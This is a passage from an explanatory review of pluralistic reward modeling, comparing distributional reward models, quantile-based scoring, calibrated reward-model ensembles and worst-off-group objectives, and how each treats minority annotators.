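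Both versions assume that the two utilities in a comparison are independent, although the same person judges both responses. In the earlier college-admissions example, 80% of students valued grant information at 0.4 and other content at 0.5, while 20% valued them at 1.0 and 0. A categorical model with these distributions would predict that grant information wins 36% of comparisons, but it wins only 20%. The extra 16 points come from pairing a high-income student's value for grant information with a low-income student's value for other content, a combination that no student holds. Training on the real votes would therefore push the fitted distributions away from the true ones.

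The mean-and-variance version also gets the means wrong here. It predicts that a response wins more than half the time only if it has the higher mean, so with two responses, it always assigns the higher mean to the winner of the vote. Predicting a distribution adds information about spread, but the earlier result still applies, and comparisons cannot in general reveal expected utility.

When Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the method on their simulated annotators, the model correctly predicted wide distributions for responses above 0.8, where the annotators disagreed. This was an easy test because each response was a single number and the disagreement started at a sharp boundary.

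### How much variation the response explains

To summarise the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt r², a standard measure from regression:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

The first term measures how much responses differ in average utility, and the second measures how much the utility of one response varies with the hidden context. An r² of 1 would mean that the response completely determines its utility. An r² of 0.53 means that hidden context accounts for 47% of the variation.

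They calculated r² for models trained on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators picked the more helpful and honest response in half of its comparisons and the less harmful response in the other half. The models received no information about which criterion applied to each comparison.

| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0.89 | 0.63 |
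| Harmlessness comparisons | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² is clearly lowest for the mixture, so the method detected that something unrecorded was affecting the judgements. But the hidden context was the labelling objective, not the annotator's group. The two objectives conflict directly on requests for dangerous instructions, whereas the demographic groups in the previous section mostly differed by modest amounts, so pooling two such groups might lower r² by much less.

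The single-objective values are also below 1. Differences between annotators could explain some of the remaining 11% and 23%, but so could careless mistakes, which also count as hidden context. A low r² is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't identify a neglected group.

r² also depends on the version of the model. The categorical model has the same r² on harmlessness data alone as the mean-and-variance model has on the mixture, so no fixed threshold separates consistent data from mixed data in both models. The categorical model's loss depends only on which of two utility values is higher, so stretching the gaps between the values could change r² without changing any predicted vote.

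### Learning a spread from ratings

If several people rate the same response, their disagreement is visible in the data, and the reward model only has to learn to predict it for new responses. In Li and colleagues' design, each annotator places a response in one of six categories, and each category has a score:

| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 1 |
| Neutral helpful, harmless | 0.5 |
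| Not helpful, harmless | −1 |
| Helpful, harmful | −1 |
| Neutral helpful, harmful | −1.5 |
| Not helpful, harmful | −3 |

A "neutral helpful" response supplies the necessary information but little else of value. The reward model is trained to predict the proportion of annotators who chose each category.

A new rating changes the proportions. Suppose nine of ten annotators chose "helpful, harmless" and one chose "neutral helpful, harmless". If an eleventh chooses "not helpful, harmful", the proportions become 82%, 9% and 9%. With real ratings, this is a running average that weights every rating equally, although Li and colleagues call it a Bayesian update. A group that supplies few ratings therefore has little effect on the target.

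The next step is smoothing, which keeps the model from learning complete certainty. If every annotator chose the same category, Li and colleagues lower its probability from 1 to, for example, 0.999 and give the remainder to the next most likely category. Ordinary smoothing would spread the remainder over all the other categories, including the harmful ones, so the target would give harm a small probability even when no annotator found the response harmful.

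The reward model then learns to predict the proportions by minimising an optimal-transport loss. Turning the predicted distribution into the true one requires moving probability between scores. Each move counts as the amount of probability moved times the difference between the two scores, and the loss is the smallest possible total.

For example, suppose 90% of annotators rate a response helpful and harmless, and 10% rate it harmless and neutral on helpfulness. One model gets the 90% right but puts the other 10% in "not helpful, harmless", at −1. Moving that 10% to its correct score of 0.5 gives an error of 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. Another model puts the 10% in "not helpful, harmful", at −3, which gives an error of 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35.

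Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting categories, does not distinguish between the two errors, because it depends only on the probability the model gives to the categories people chose. If each model gives a probability of 0.001 to "neutral helpful, harmless", the cross-entropy is 0.79 for both.

The transport loss has a limitation too, because two categories, "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful", share a score of −1. Moving probability between them does not change the loss, so unlike cross-entropy, it cannot distinguish a response that 10% of annotators found useless from one that 10% considered harmful.

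The number of ratings per response also matters. With only a few, the transport loss can lead the model to ignore a minority that cross-entropy would preserve. Suppose 80% of annotators find a certain kind of response helpful and harmless, 20% find it unhelpful and harmful, and a developer collects three ratings for each such response. All three raters will belong to the 80% about 51% of the time. In this case, the transport loss is proportional to the absolute error in the predicted share of dissenters, so predicting the median share minimises it. The median is zero because more than half of the samples contain no dissenters, so the model does best by predicting unanimous approval. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts the average share, 20%.

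Before training the policy, Li and colleagues reduce each predicted distribution to its average score. They state that a response favoured by a larger share of the population gets a higher reward, but this is false if "favoured" means preferred in a head-to-head vote. If 60% find a response helpful and harmless and 40% find it unhelpful and harmful, its average score is −0.6. A response that everyone finds harmless and neutral in helpfulness scores 0.5, although 60% would vote for the first response. Like the 0-to-1 scores in the college-admissions example, the average reflects strength of preference only if each category means the same to every annotator. The developer must also choose how many points harm is worth.

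### Tests with a simulated crowd

Li and colleagues trained their reward model on judgements simulated by a language model. They took 12,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and asked a commercial language model to estimate how the judgements of a wide range of people would be distributed across the six categories. They then adjusted the estimates with ratings from the same model in various roles, including a strict scientist, an impulsive teenager and an eccentric artist.

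For each response that the original annotator had rejected, Li and colleagues told the language model in the prompt that people considered the response worse than the other one and that the estimate should reflect this. The supposedly diverse opinions therefore depended on the original verdict. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated distributions are biased and recommend collecting real ratings. Their setup also avoided the problem of having few ratings, because the language model estimated the proportions for an entire population at once.

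Li and colleagues trained reward models with 1.3 billion parameters and used them to train three larger language models. In one evaluation, the distributional reward model predicted that 30.0% of people would find responses helpful and harmless when they came from the 2.7-billion-parameter language model it had been used to train, compared with 24.2% when that language model was trained with an ordinary reward model. This comparison is circular because the first language model had been trained to score well with the distributional reward model.

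A more informative evaluation used prompts from a different dataset and had judges choose the best of five responses. The policies were all versions of Llama-2-7B, and the figures show how often each produced the winning response:

| Reward model used for training | Human judges | Simulated judges (range over seven roles) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 12.7–16.4% |
| Bradley–Terry | 17.0% | 17.8–25.5% |
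| Distributional, cross-entropy loss | 17.8% | 10.8–20.4% |
| Distributional, Wasserstein loss | 21.9% | 15.2–22.1% |
| Distributional, optimal-transport loss | 29.7% | 24.6–31.3% |

The optimal-transport version won most often with every kind of judge. Predicting a distribution was not enough by itself to beat the Bradley–Terry model consistently. When trained with cross-entropy, the distributional model barely beat it among human judges and lost to it in six of the seven simulated roles. The Wasserstein distance is a form of optimal-transport distance, so the eight-point gap between the Wasserstein and optimal-transport versions is hard to explain. Chance or details of training may account for some of it.

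The distributional models also learned from a commercial language model's detailed estimates of response quality, while an ordinary reward model needs only the label for the better response. Some of the improvement could come from this extra information. A higher overall win rate also doesn't show which people preferred the responses, so we can't tell from the experiment whether any minority group was better off.

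### Disagreement and lack of data

A wide distribution is meant to show that people disagree, not that the reward model has seen too little data. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that their distributions would not necessarily shrink to a point even with unlimited data. If 1,000 annotators split evenly over a response, the developer knows the vote share quite precisely, and another 1,000 judgements would not narrow the disagreement.

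If all three annotators approve of a response, the data contain no disagreement, but the developer has learned little about how people in general would judge it. A response that 63% of people dislike would still get three approvals out of three about one time in twenty. More judgements would reduce this uncertainty, whereas a real conflict between annotators requires a decision about whose preference to follow.

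Developers often estimate a reward model's uncertainty by training several copies on the same data from different random starting points and checking where their scores differ. If several distributional reward models trained this way all predicted an even split in annotators' judgements, that would indicate strong disagreement among annotators and little uncertainty about that disagreement.

Minority groups are at particular risk if developers confuse the two. Suppose nobody from a group judged any responses about a topic on which its members have unusual views. The predicted distributions for that topic could be narrow because the annotators who did judge those responses agreed, but this is evidence of agreement only among people like those annotators.

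The predicted spread can also come from the reward model's own limitations. If annotators react to a feature of the text that the model hasn't learned to recognise, their choices will seem inconsistent given the features it does recognise, and predicting a wider distribution will lower the loss. More data or a larger model might then narrow a spread that had looked like disagreement between annotators.

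### Why comparisons may not identify the spread

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examine a further problem with the mean-and-variance model, which is that the size of a standard deviation can't be interpreted on its own. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the model's predictions unchanged, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 0.5 predict a 92% vote share, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 5.

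If the same constant and multiplier applied to all responses, this would do little harm. A developer could still see which responses had wider distributions, and r² would be unaffected. But annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so in principle the constant and multiplier can differ from one prompt to the next. Comparisons alone then can't establish whether people disagree more about an answer on immigration than about a recipe. Only the similarities that the reward model finds between prompts limit how much the constant and multiplier can differ.

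Even within one prompt, there may be too few comparisons to determine the mean and width of each response's distribution. With two responses, there is only one vote share, and a large difference in means with wide distributions fits it as well as a small difference with narrow ones. With three responses, there are three vote shares, but four means and widths remain unknown even after the developer fixes the constant and the multiplier.

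Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding anchor labels, which record whether a response is better than each of two fixed thresholds. In everyday terms, the labels sort responses into bad, normal and good. For a response with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of exceeding a threshold τ is Φ((μ − τ)/σ). Two thresholds give two equations, enough to solve for both unknowns:

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

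μ = τ₁ + σ × z₁

Here z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the two observed probabilities. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements place a response above 0 and 50% above 1, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both about 1. If 98% place another response above 0 and 50% above 1, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is about 0.5.

Training minimises the comparison loss plus a weighted loss for the anchor labels. Fang and colleagues prove that the errors in the estimated means and standard deviations shrink as both datasets grow, and that the smaller dataset limits how accurate the estimates can be. The proof assumes that utilities are normally distributed and that the thresholds mean the same to everyone. If one group is stricter about what counts as good, its strictness will appear as spread in the estimated utilities. Two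 thresholds also can't show whether a normal distribution is appropriate, because some normal distribution will fit any two probabilities exactly.

In a simulation with known answers, the model with anchors recovered both the means and the standard deviations, while models trained on comparisons alone did not. Fang and colleagues then used four real datasets in which annotators or language-model judges had disagreed. Without anchors, the predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, which suggests that the model had not learned the spread separately from quality. Anchors weakened the correlation, but this does not prove that the predicted spread was more accurate, because people may really agree more about some levels of quality than others.

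Preference datasets seldom include anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them for these datasets with a separate reward model or with language models from DeepSeek acting as judges. A single scorer labelled each response, so the anchors contain no disagreement between people. If the reward model being trained could predict the scorer's labels perfectly, the anchor loss would be lowest when its predicted distribution had no spread.

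The results below are for 3-billion-parameter models trained on two of the datasets and tested on the public benchmarks RewardBench and PPE-P. The anchors came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Training data | Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley–Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
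| MultiPref | Mean and variance | 73.2% | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley–Terry | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance | 78.7% | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance, with anchors | 83.8% | 61.4% | 0.246 |

Anchors raised accuracy substantially on RewardBench, but accuracy depends only on which response has the higher mean. The labels also provide information about which responses a capable judge considers good, and that could improve the means regardless of the spread. On PPE-P, anchors improved the Brier score, which does depend on the spread, by 0.018 with HelpSteer3 and by 0.003 with MultiPref, where the ordinary Bradley–Terry model did better than the anchored one. Fang and colleagues therefore prove convincingly that anchors can identify the spread, but they have weaker evidence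 that their generated labels make it match disagreement between people.

### Telling a split vote from a unanimous one

Zhang and colleagues tested reward models' predictions against real annotators' disagreements. They showed that ordinary reward models are about as confident on pairs that annotators disagree about as on other pairs, and they trained distributional models to detect which pairs cause disagreement.

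The mean-and-variance model uses more of what annotators recorded than distributional preference learning does. In MultiPref, annotators could call two responses tied, or prefer one slightly or significantly. The model treats a difference in utility of less than 0.5 as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. These cut-offs fix the scale of the utilities, so multiplying all the means and standard deviations by ten would change the predictions.

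Graded answers also distinguish indifference from conflict. Suppose annotators split evenly on two pairs of responses, with a mean difference of zero for each. The model predicts 38% ties and 13% significant preferences for a pair whose difference has a standard deviation of 1, but 13% ties and 62% significant preferences if the standard deviation is 3. If annotators recorded only which response won, both pairs would show a 50–50 split.

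Zhang and colleagues also drop the assumption of independence. When two responses are similar, an annotator who likes one will probably like the other, so the standard deviation of the difference becomes

√(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B))

The method sets the correlation ρ in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, so it cannot represent a negative correlation like the one in the college-admissions example.

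For HelpSteer2, where annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the distribution of ratings. Their design resembles Li and colleagues' but uses ratings from real people. A response counts as divisive if the classifier predicts that it is likely to receive both a 1 and a 5.

The table compares these models on about 500 test examples from each dataset. The detection score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed, so guessing would score 0.5. For single-score models, Zhang and colleagues treated a smaller difference in reward as a sign of division.

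| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every judgement | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Distributional preference learning | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
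| Classifier of 1–5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The single-score models did slightly worse than guessing, even when they trained on every judgement. All the distributional models did better than guessing, and the one that learned from individual ratings did best on HelpSteer2. But its score of 0.648 means it would still put the pairs in the wrong order about 35% of the time. A developer who used it to select contested responses for special treatment would miss many of them and include many that people agree about.

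Distributional preference learning also predicted the preferred response poorly, with accuracy close to chance on MultiPref. On HH-RLHF, however, Siththaranjan and colleagues had found that their mean-and-variance model was as accurate as an ordinary reward model. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are much smaller than HH-RLHF, and Zhang and colleagues trained this version themselves, so the low accuracy may not be typical of the method.

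Prompting a language model to compare the responses did not solve the problem either. On MultiPref, the model chose a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. These results are a reason for caution about simulated crowds like Li and colleagues', although estimating a range of opinions is a different task from choosing a winner.

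Zhang and colleagues also used their classifier to look for contested requests in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. For each prompt, they averaged the predicted divisiveness of responses from five leading language models, then read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and another 8 were ambiguous. The classifier can therefore find some plausible disputes without new annotators, but Zhang and colleagues read only the highest-ranked prompts, so the count doesn't show how many it missed.

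## How a predicted distribution is used to choose a response

A reward model can predict which responses divide people, but how a developer uses those predictions determines whether a minority's predicted dissatisfaction affects the responses users receive. Policy training needs one number for each response, so the developer has to reduce the predicted distribution to a score. This can be the average or a score from near the bottom of the distribution. Alternatively, the developer can keep several reward models, train a policy on each, and divide the output among the policies.

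### The average score

Li and colleagues train the policy on the average of the predicted scores. Despite their claim, this average can be lower for the response that more people favour. In the last section's example, 60% of annotators rated response A at 1 and 40% rated it at −3, while everyone rated response B at 0.5. A's average is therefore −0.6, lower than B's, even though 60% of annotators rated A higher.

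The proof redefines "favoured" so that a response counts as more widely accepted if its distribution is closer, in transport distance, to that of an ideal response that everybody rates helpful and harmless. The ideal response has all its probability at the top score of 1, so the distance is exactly 1 minus the average score, or 1.6 for A and 0.5 for B. The proof therefore establishes only that the response with the higher average has the higher average, and it does not use the number of people who prefer each response.

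In this example the average protects the 40%, because each of them would lose 3.5 points if the policy produced A. It gives less protection to a smaller group with less at stake. Suppose 90% rate A at 1 and B at 0.5, while the other 10% rate A at −1 and B at 1. A has the higher average, 0.80 to 0.55, so the 10% get the response they dislike.

A has the higher average score whenever the majority's total gain exceeds the minority's total loss. On Li and colleagues' scale, nobody can lose more than 4 points, the distance from 1 to −3. If A gives each member of the majority an extra 0.5, a minority smaller than one ninth of the annotators can't change the outcome, however badly A suits them. Scoring the worst category at −10 would lower that threshold to about 4%. The developer's choice of scores therefore partly determines how large a minority must be to affect the result.

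If a developer ranks responses only by the average of the predicted distribution, an ordinary reward model fitted to the ratings by least squares would, with enough data, learn the same averages and produce the same ranking. Predicting the whole distribution may help a reward model learn, but two responses with the same average still get the same reward, even if one divides people and the other doesn't.

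### A score from near the bottom

Imagine lining up the annotators from the one who gave a response the lowest score to the one who gave it the highest. The 5% quantile is the score of the person one twentieth of the way along the line. A developer who trains on a low quantile judges each response by the people it satisfies least. The table applies several quantiles to the two examples:

| Split of annotators | Response | Average | 5% quantile | 20% quantile | Median |
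|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | A | −0.60 | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| 60–40 | B | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90–10 | A | 0.80 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90–10 | B | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the 90–10 split, ranking responses by their 5% quantile selects B, unlike ranking by the average. Ranking by the 20% quantile selects A, because the person a fifth of the way along the line belongs to the majority. A group that makes up 10% of annotators therefore determines the result at the 5% quantile but has no effect on it at the 20% quantile. A developer who chooses a quantile is setting how small a group can be before its ratings stop affecting the reward, usually without knowing how large the groups are.

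These figures use the exact distributions. The mean-and-variance model replaces them with normal distributions, whose 1% quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. In the 90–10 example, A has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, and B has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15. With normal distributions, B scores higher at every quantile below about 29%, including the 20% quantile, where A scores higher with the exact distributions.

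The normal version can also penalize a response because some people rate it highly. Suppose everyone rates a third response, C, at 0.5. Nobody likes C more than B, and 10% like B more. But B's ratings vary, so its estimated 1% quantile is 0.55 − 2.33 × 0.15, or about 0.20, and the rule prefers C. The categorical model can avoid this mistake because it doesn't assume the ratings are distributed symmetrically.

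### A test on jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the 1% quantile on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. At first the reward models could infer the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time.

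The test set contained 187 pairs of responses from ChatGPT and Claude to jailbreak prompts, with one safe and one harmful response in each pair. The table shows the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how accurately it predicted which response annotators found more helpful on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
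|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using the 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the mean, both distributional models did slightly worse than the standard one. They did better than it only when responses were ranked by a low quantile. One pair of responses consisted of a harmful article and a refusal, both written for a prompt requesting a Wikipedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful article a higher mean but also a much wider distribution, so the refusal had the higher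 1% quantile.

The categorical model got 25 of the 187 pairs wrong (13.4%), compared with 47 for the standard model, a difference that is probably too large to be chance. The mean-and-variance model got 38 wrong, and its gap of nine pairs from the standard model could easily be chance. Helpfulness was about two percentage points lower than with the standard model.

The experiment supports using a low quantile to guard against harmful responses, but it is weak evidence that doing so protects minority annotators. About half of the training labels came from the harmlessness criterion, so objections to harmful responses were common in the data. It is much less clear whether a reward model could learn the objections of 3% of annotators well enough for a 1% quantile to reflect them. MultiPref, for example, has four annotators per pair, so a model trained on it would have to infer the views of the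 least satisfied 1% from many similar responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also ranked existing responses and did not train a chatbot on the quantile. Training pushes a policy toward responses with high rewards, which may include some whose bottom percentile the reward model has overestimated.

### Vetoes and repeated losses

Choosing responses by a low quantile can let almost any small group of annotators block a response. Suppose 98% of annotators rate a response at 1 and 2% rate it at −3, while everyone rates a harmless but useless alternative at −1. The 1% quantile rule selects the useless response, although it leaves 98% of people two points worse off. The result is the same whether the 2% face real harm, dislike a viewpoint or clicked the wrong button.

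Siththaranjan and colleagues' warning about catering to the most extreme preferences applies especially to choosing responses by their 1% quantile. Any group larger than 1% could block a response by giving it the lowest rating, so annotators who care about the result have a reason to exaggerate. On a question that splits people into two hostile camps, each camp might rate the other's preferred answer at −3. Both answers would then have the same 1% quantile, even if one camp were nine times as large as the other. An evasive answer that everyone found useless would score higher than either.

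Neither the average nor a quantile shows whether the same people are dissatisfied every time. Suppose a policy answers ten prompts, and each time 90% of people rate its response at 1 and 10% rate it at −1. If the same tenth of people is dissatisfied on every prompt, they average −1 and everyone else averages 1. If a different tenth is dissatisfied each time, everyone averages 0.8. The reward model's predictions are identical in the two cases because it predicts a separate distribution for each response. A max-min objective can distinguish the cases by measuring each group's reward over many prompts, but this requires knowing who belongs to which group.

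### Several reward models

An ensemble of reward models, each of which scores every response, can represent viewpoints that carry over from one prompt to the next. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a way to build one without knowing who gave which judgement. Each reward model has a weight, and the weights add up to one. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer A equals the share of annotators who prefer A. The calibration error measures how far it falls short:

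calibration error = average over pairs of (ensemble's share − actual vote share)²

A single Bradley–Terry model couldn't match the three vote shares in the earlier example, where 60% of annotators ranked three responses a, b, c and 40% ranked them b, c, a. Two reward models with those rankings, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, match all three shares exactly.

For more complicated populations, Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general unless P = NP, even for a single prompt with every vote share known. But an approximately calibrated ensemble can be small. They prove that about 1/(4ε) reward models are enough to reduce the error to ε, regardless of how many annotators or prompts there are.

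The proof uses k annotators picked at random, with each one's reward function given a weight of 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers A, the share in the sample will be p on average, with a variance of p(1 − p)/k. This variance is at most 1/(4k), so the expected calibration error is too. At least one sample must have an error no larger than the average, so an ensemble with an error of 1/(4k) or less exists. With 25 reward models, the error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

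An ensemble can have a low calibration error and still leave out a minority completely. If 5% of annotators disagree with everyone else on every pair, an ensemble that leaves them out predicts that 100% of annotators prefer a response when 95% do. Its error is 0.05², or 0.0025, which is a quarter of the bound for 25 reward models. Leaving out a group of 10% gives an error of 0.01, and the error is smaller if the group disagrees on only some pairs. A random sample of 25 annotators would also miss a 5% group entirely about 28% of the time.

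Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove outlier reward models, which might endorse behaviour most annotators would reject, without raising the calibration error too much. They call a reward model an outlier if its rate of disagreement with a random annotator about a random pair is far above the lowest achievable rate. Removing outliers has a limited effect on calibration because they can have only a limited total weight.

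The guarantee is weak when annotators are seriously divided. If every vote splits 80–20, even the best reward model disagrees with a random annotator at least 20% of the time. With a calibration error of 0.01, either the theorem's outlier threshold is 100% or higher, so nothing counts as an outlier, or the theorem allows removals that could ruin the calibration.

The removal procedure may also exclude minority views, because it discards the reward models furthest from the ensemble's combined predictions. A reward model that accurately represents an unusual group is likely to be among them. Since being unusual is not evidence of being harmful, a developer who wants to exclude dangerous views would do better to test for danger directly.

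### Learning an ensemble from real votes

Halpern and colleagues build their ensembles one reward model at a time. They train the first to match the vote shares, train the next on the first one's errors, and adjust all the weights after each addition. The method needs vote shares but no annotator identities.

Vote shares from a few annotators are noisy. If the true split on a pair is 60–40 and four people judge it, chance adds an average of 0.06 to an ensemble's measured error. Halpern and colleagues prove that this addition is the same for every ensemble, so with enough pairs, the ensemble with the lowest measured error is still the right one to aim for.

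Eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B were trained on each of four datasets. Human annotators judged the response pairs in three of the datasets, and ten existing reward models acted as the annotators in the fourth, PersonalLLM. The benchmark was the lowest calibration error that a single reward model could achieve if it sided with the majority on every pair and treated each verdict as unanimous. Ensembles of two to four reward models had lower calibration error than this benchmark on all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

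That limit is easier to beat than it sounds. Take any reward model and its exact opposite, and give them equal weight. This ensemble predicts a 50–50 vote on every pair and has learned nothing about what people prefer. A little algebra shows that its error is still below the limit whenever the average majority is smaller than 75%:

| Dataset | Preference pairs | Average annotators per pair | Average majority | 50–50 ensemble's error, relative to the limit |
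|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 0.12 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% | 0.09 higher |

The last column assumes that the test prompts resemble the rest of each dataset. If they do, only the result on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, clearly required the ensemble to learn which responses people preferred. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would be a more demanding comparison than the limit, because it also predicts a probability for each pair and doesn't have to treat every vote as unanimous. Zhang and colleagues found those probabilities nearly useless for identifying divided pairs, so an ensemble could well do better, but beating the limit doesn't show that it does.

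To see whether the reward models differed, Halpern and colleagues had each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts. They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 between reward models trained on MultiPref and from 0.22 to 0.50 between those trained on Reddit TL;DR. The rankings clearly differed, but this could reflect noise as well as distinct viewpoints. Noise is possible because each new reward model trains on the errors left by the others, and some of those errors come from having only a few annotators.

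The reward models' top-ranked responses were less varied than might be expected from the correlations. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, five reward models all ranked cautious, neutral answers highest, including one that emphasized moral guidance and another that described some parts as confirmed by history. For a question about the most difficult sport, two of the five ranked the same answer highest. Halpern and colleagues picked these prompts as illustrations and selected from existing responses instead of training a policy on each reward model. Without annotator identities, they also couldn't check whether any reward model matched a real group's preferences.

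### Dividing the output among policies

Once each reward model has its own policy, the simplest way to divide responses among the policies is to pick one at random for each request, with probabilities equal to the weights. Suppose two reward models with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 represent the two sides of an 80–20 split. Users on both sides then get the minority's preferred response a fifth of the time, which is the drawback of proportional influence described earlier. Users get the response they prefer on 68% of requests, down from 80% under a policy that always gives the majority's preferred response.

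These figures assume that each policy always produces the response its reward model prefers, which is nearly true if β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, is small. When one policy learned from pooled judgements, a small β almost eliminated the minority's response. With an ensemble, a small β makes the output follow the weights more closely. With a larger β, each policy also produces some responses that its reward model ranks lower, and the shares depend partly on the reference policy.

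With more than two responses, a calibrated ensemble can give the wrong shares even when β is tiny, because populations with different favourites can produce identical votes. In the earlier example of two such populations, an ensemble trained on votes from the first (a, b, c and c, b, a) could learn the rankings of the second (b, a, c and c, a, b) and still be perfectly calibrated. Sampling from its policies would produce b half the time, although it is nobody's favourite, and would never produce a, which half of the annotators want most. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise judgements can't determine these shares and suggest asking annotators to rank larger sets of responses or pick the best of several.

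They recommend random sampling mainly for creative work. For highly contested or sensitive questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. Sampling would be a strange way to handle a medical or political question, since a user who asked twice could get conflicting answers with no sign that they came from different policies.

Another option is to match each user with the policy that suits them. In the 80–20 example, this could give everyone the response they prefer. But users would have to state a preference, and someone would have to work out which reward model corresponds to it. This is harder for an ensemble trained on anonymous votes, because its reward models are unlabeled and may not represent any actual group.

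The system can also query every policy and show the user several answers, or combine them into one. Wu and Bodhwani call this goal Overton pluralism and distinguish it from reproducing the population's shares, using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their hypothetical population, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep the current access. A system that reproduces those shares gives each user one of the three positions, so half of users see only the case for broad expansion. A system that aims for Overton pluralism presents all three positions to everyone.

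Listing different views in one answer doesn't require accurate vote shares, and a small group's position will always appear if the developer considers it worth including. But the developer has to decide whether to include a view held by 2% of people, whereas sampling would show it in 2% of answers. Lists work better for opinions than for style. An answer can describe three positions on car-free streets, but it can't be both short and long, and a user who wanted a brief reply is worse off with a list of alternatives.

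There is little evidence on whether answers that present a range of views represent minority groups well. Wu and Bodhwani classified 29 papers by their goal and by whose preferences the researchers used as a reference. Four of the papers dealt with presenting a range of views, and all four used an overall population as the reference. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible work that used a particular country or demographic group instead.

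## Training for the worst-off group

Dividing the output among several policies gives a minority some of the responses it wants, but users receive them more or less at random. A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can instead fit a reward model for each group, estimate how well a single policy does for each group, and train that policy on some combination of the groups' rewards.

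### From the average to the minimum

Many of the combinations in the literature are power means. If the groups' rewards are u₁, u₂ and so on, and their weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to one, then

power mean = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + …)^(1/p)

When p = 1, the power mean is the weighted average of the groups' rewards. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and maximising it gives the same result as maximising the Nash product, which is the groups' rewards multiplied together. As p falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest reward, which a max-min objective maximises. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses these three cases as its main objectives for training on several parties' preferences.

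Suppose the majority supplies 80% of the judgements and the minority 20%, and a developer can choose between three policies:

| Policy | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average, weighted by size | Average, equal weights | Geometric mean, weighted by size | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
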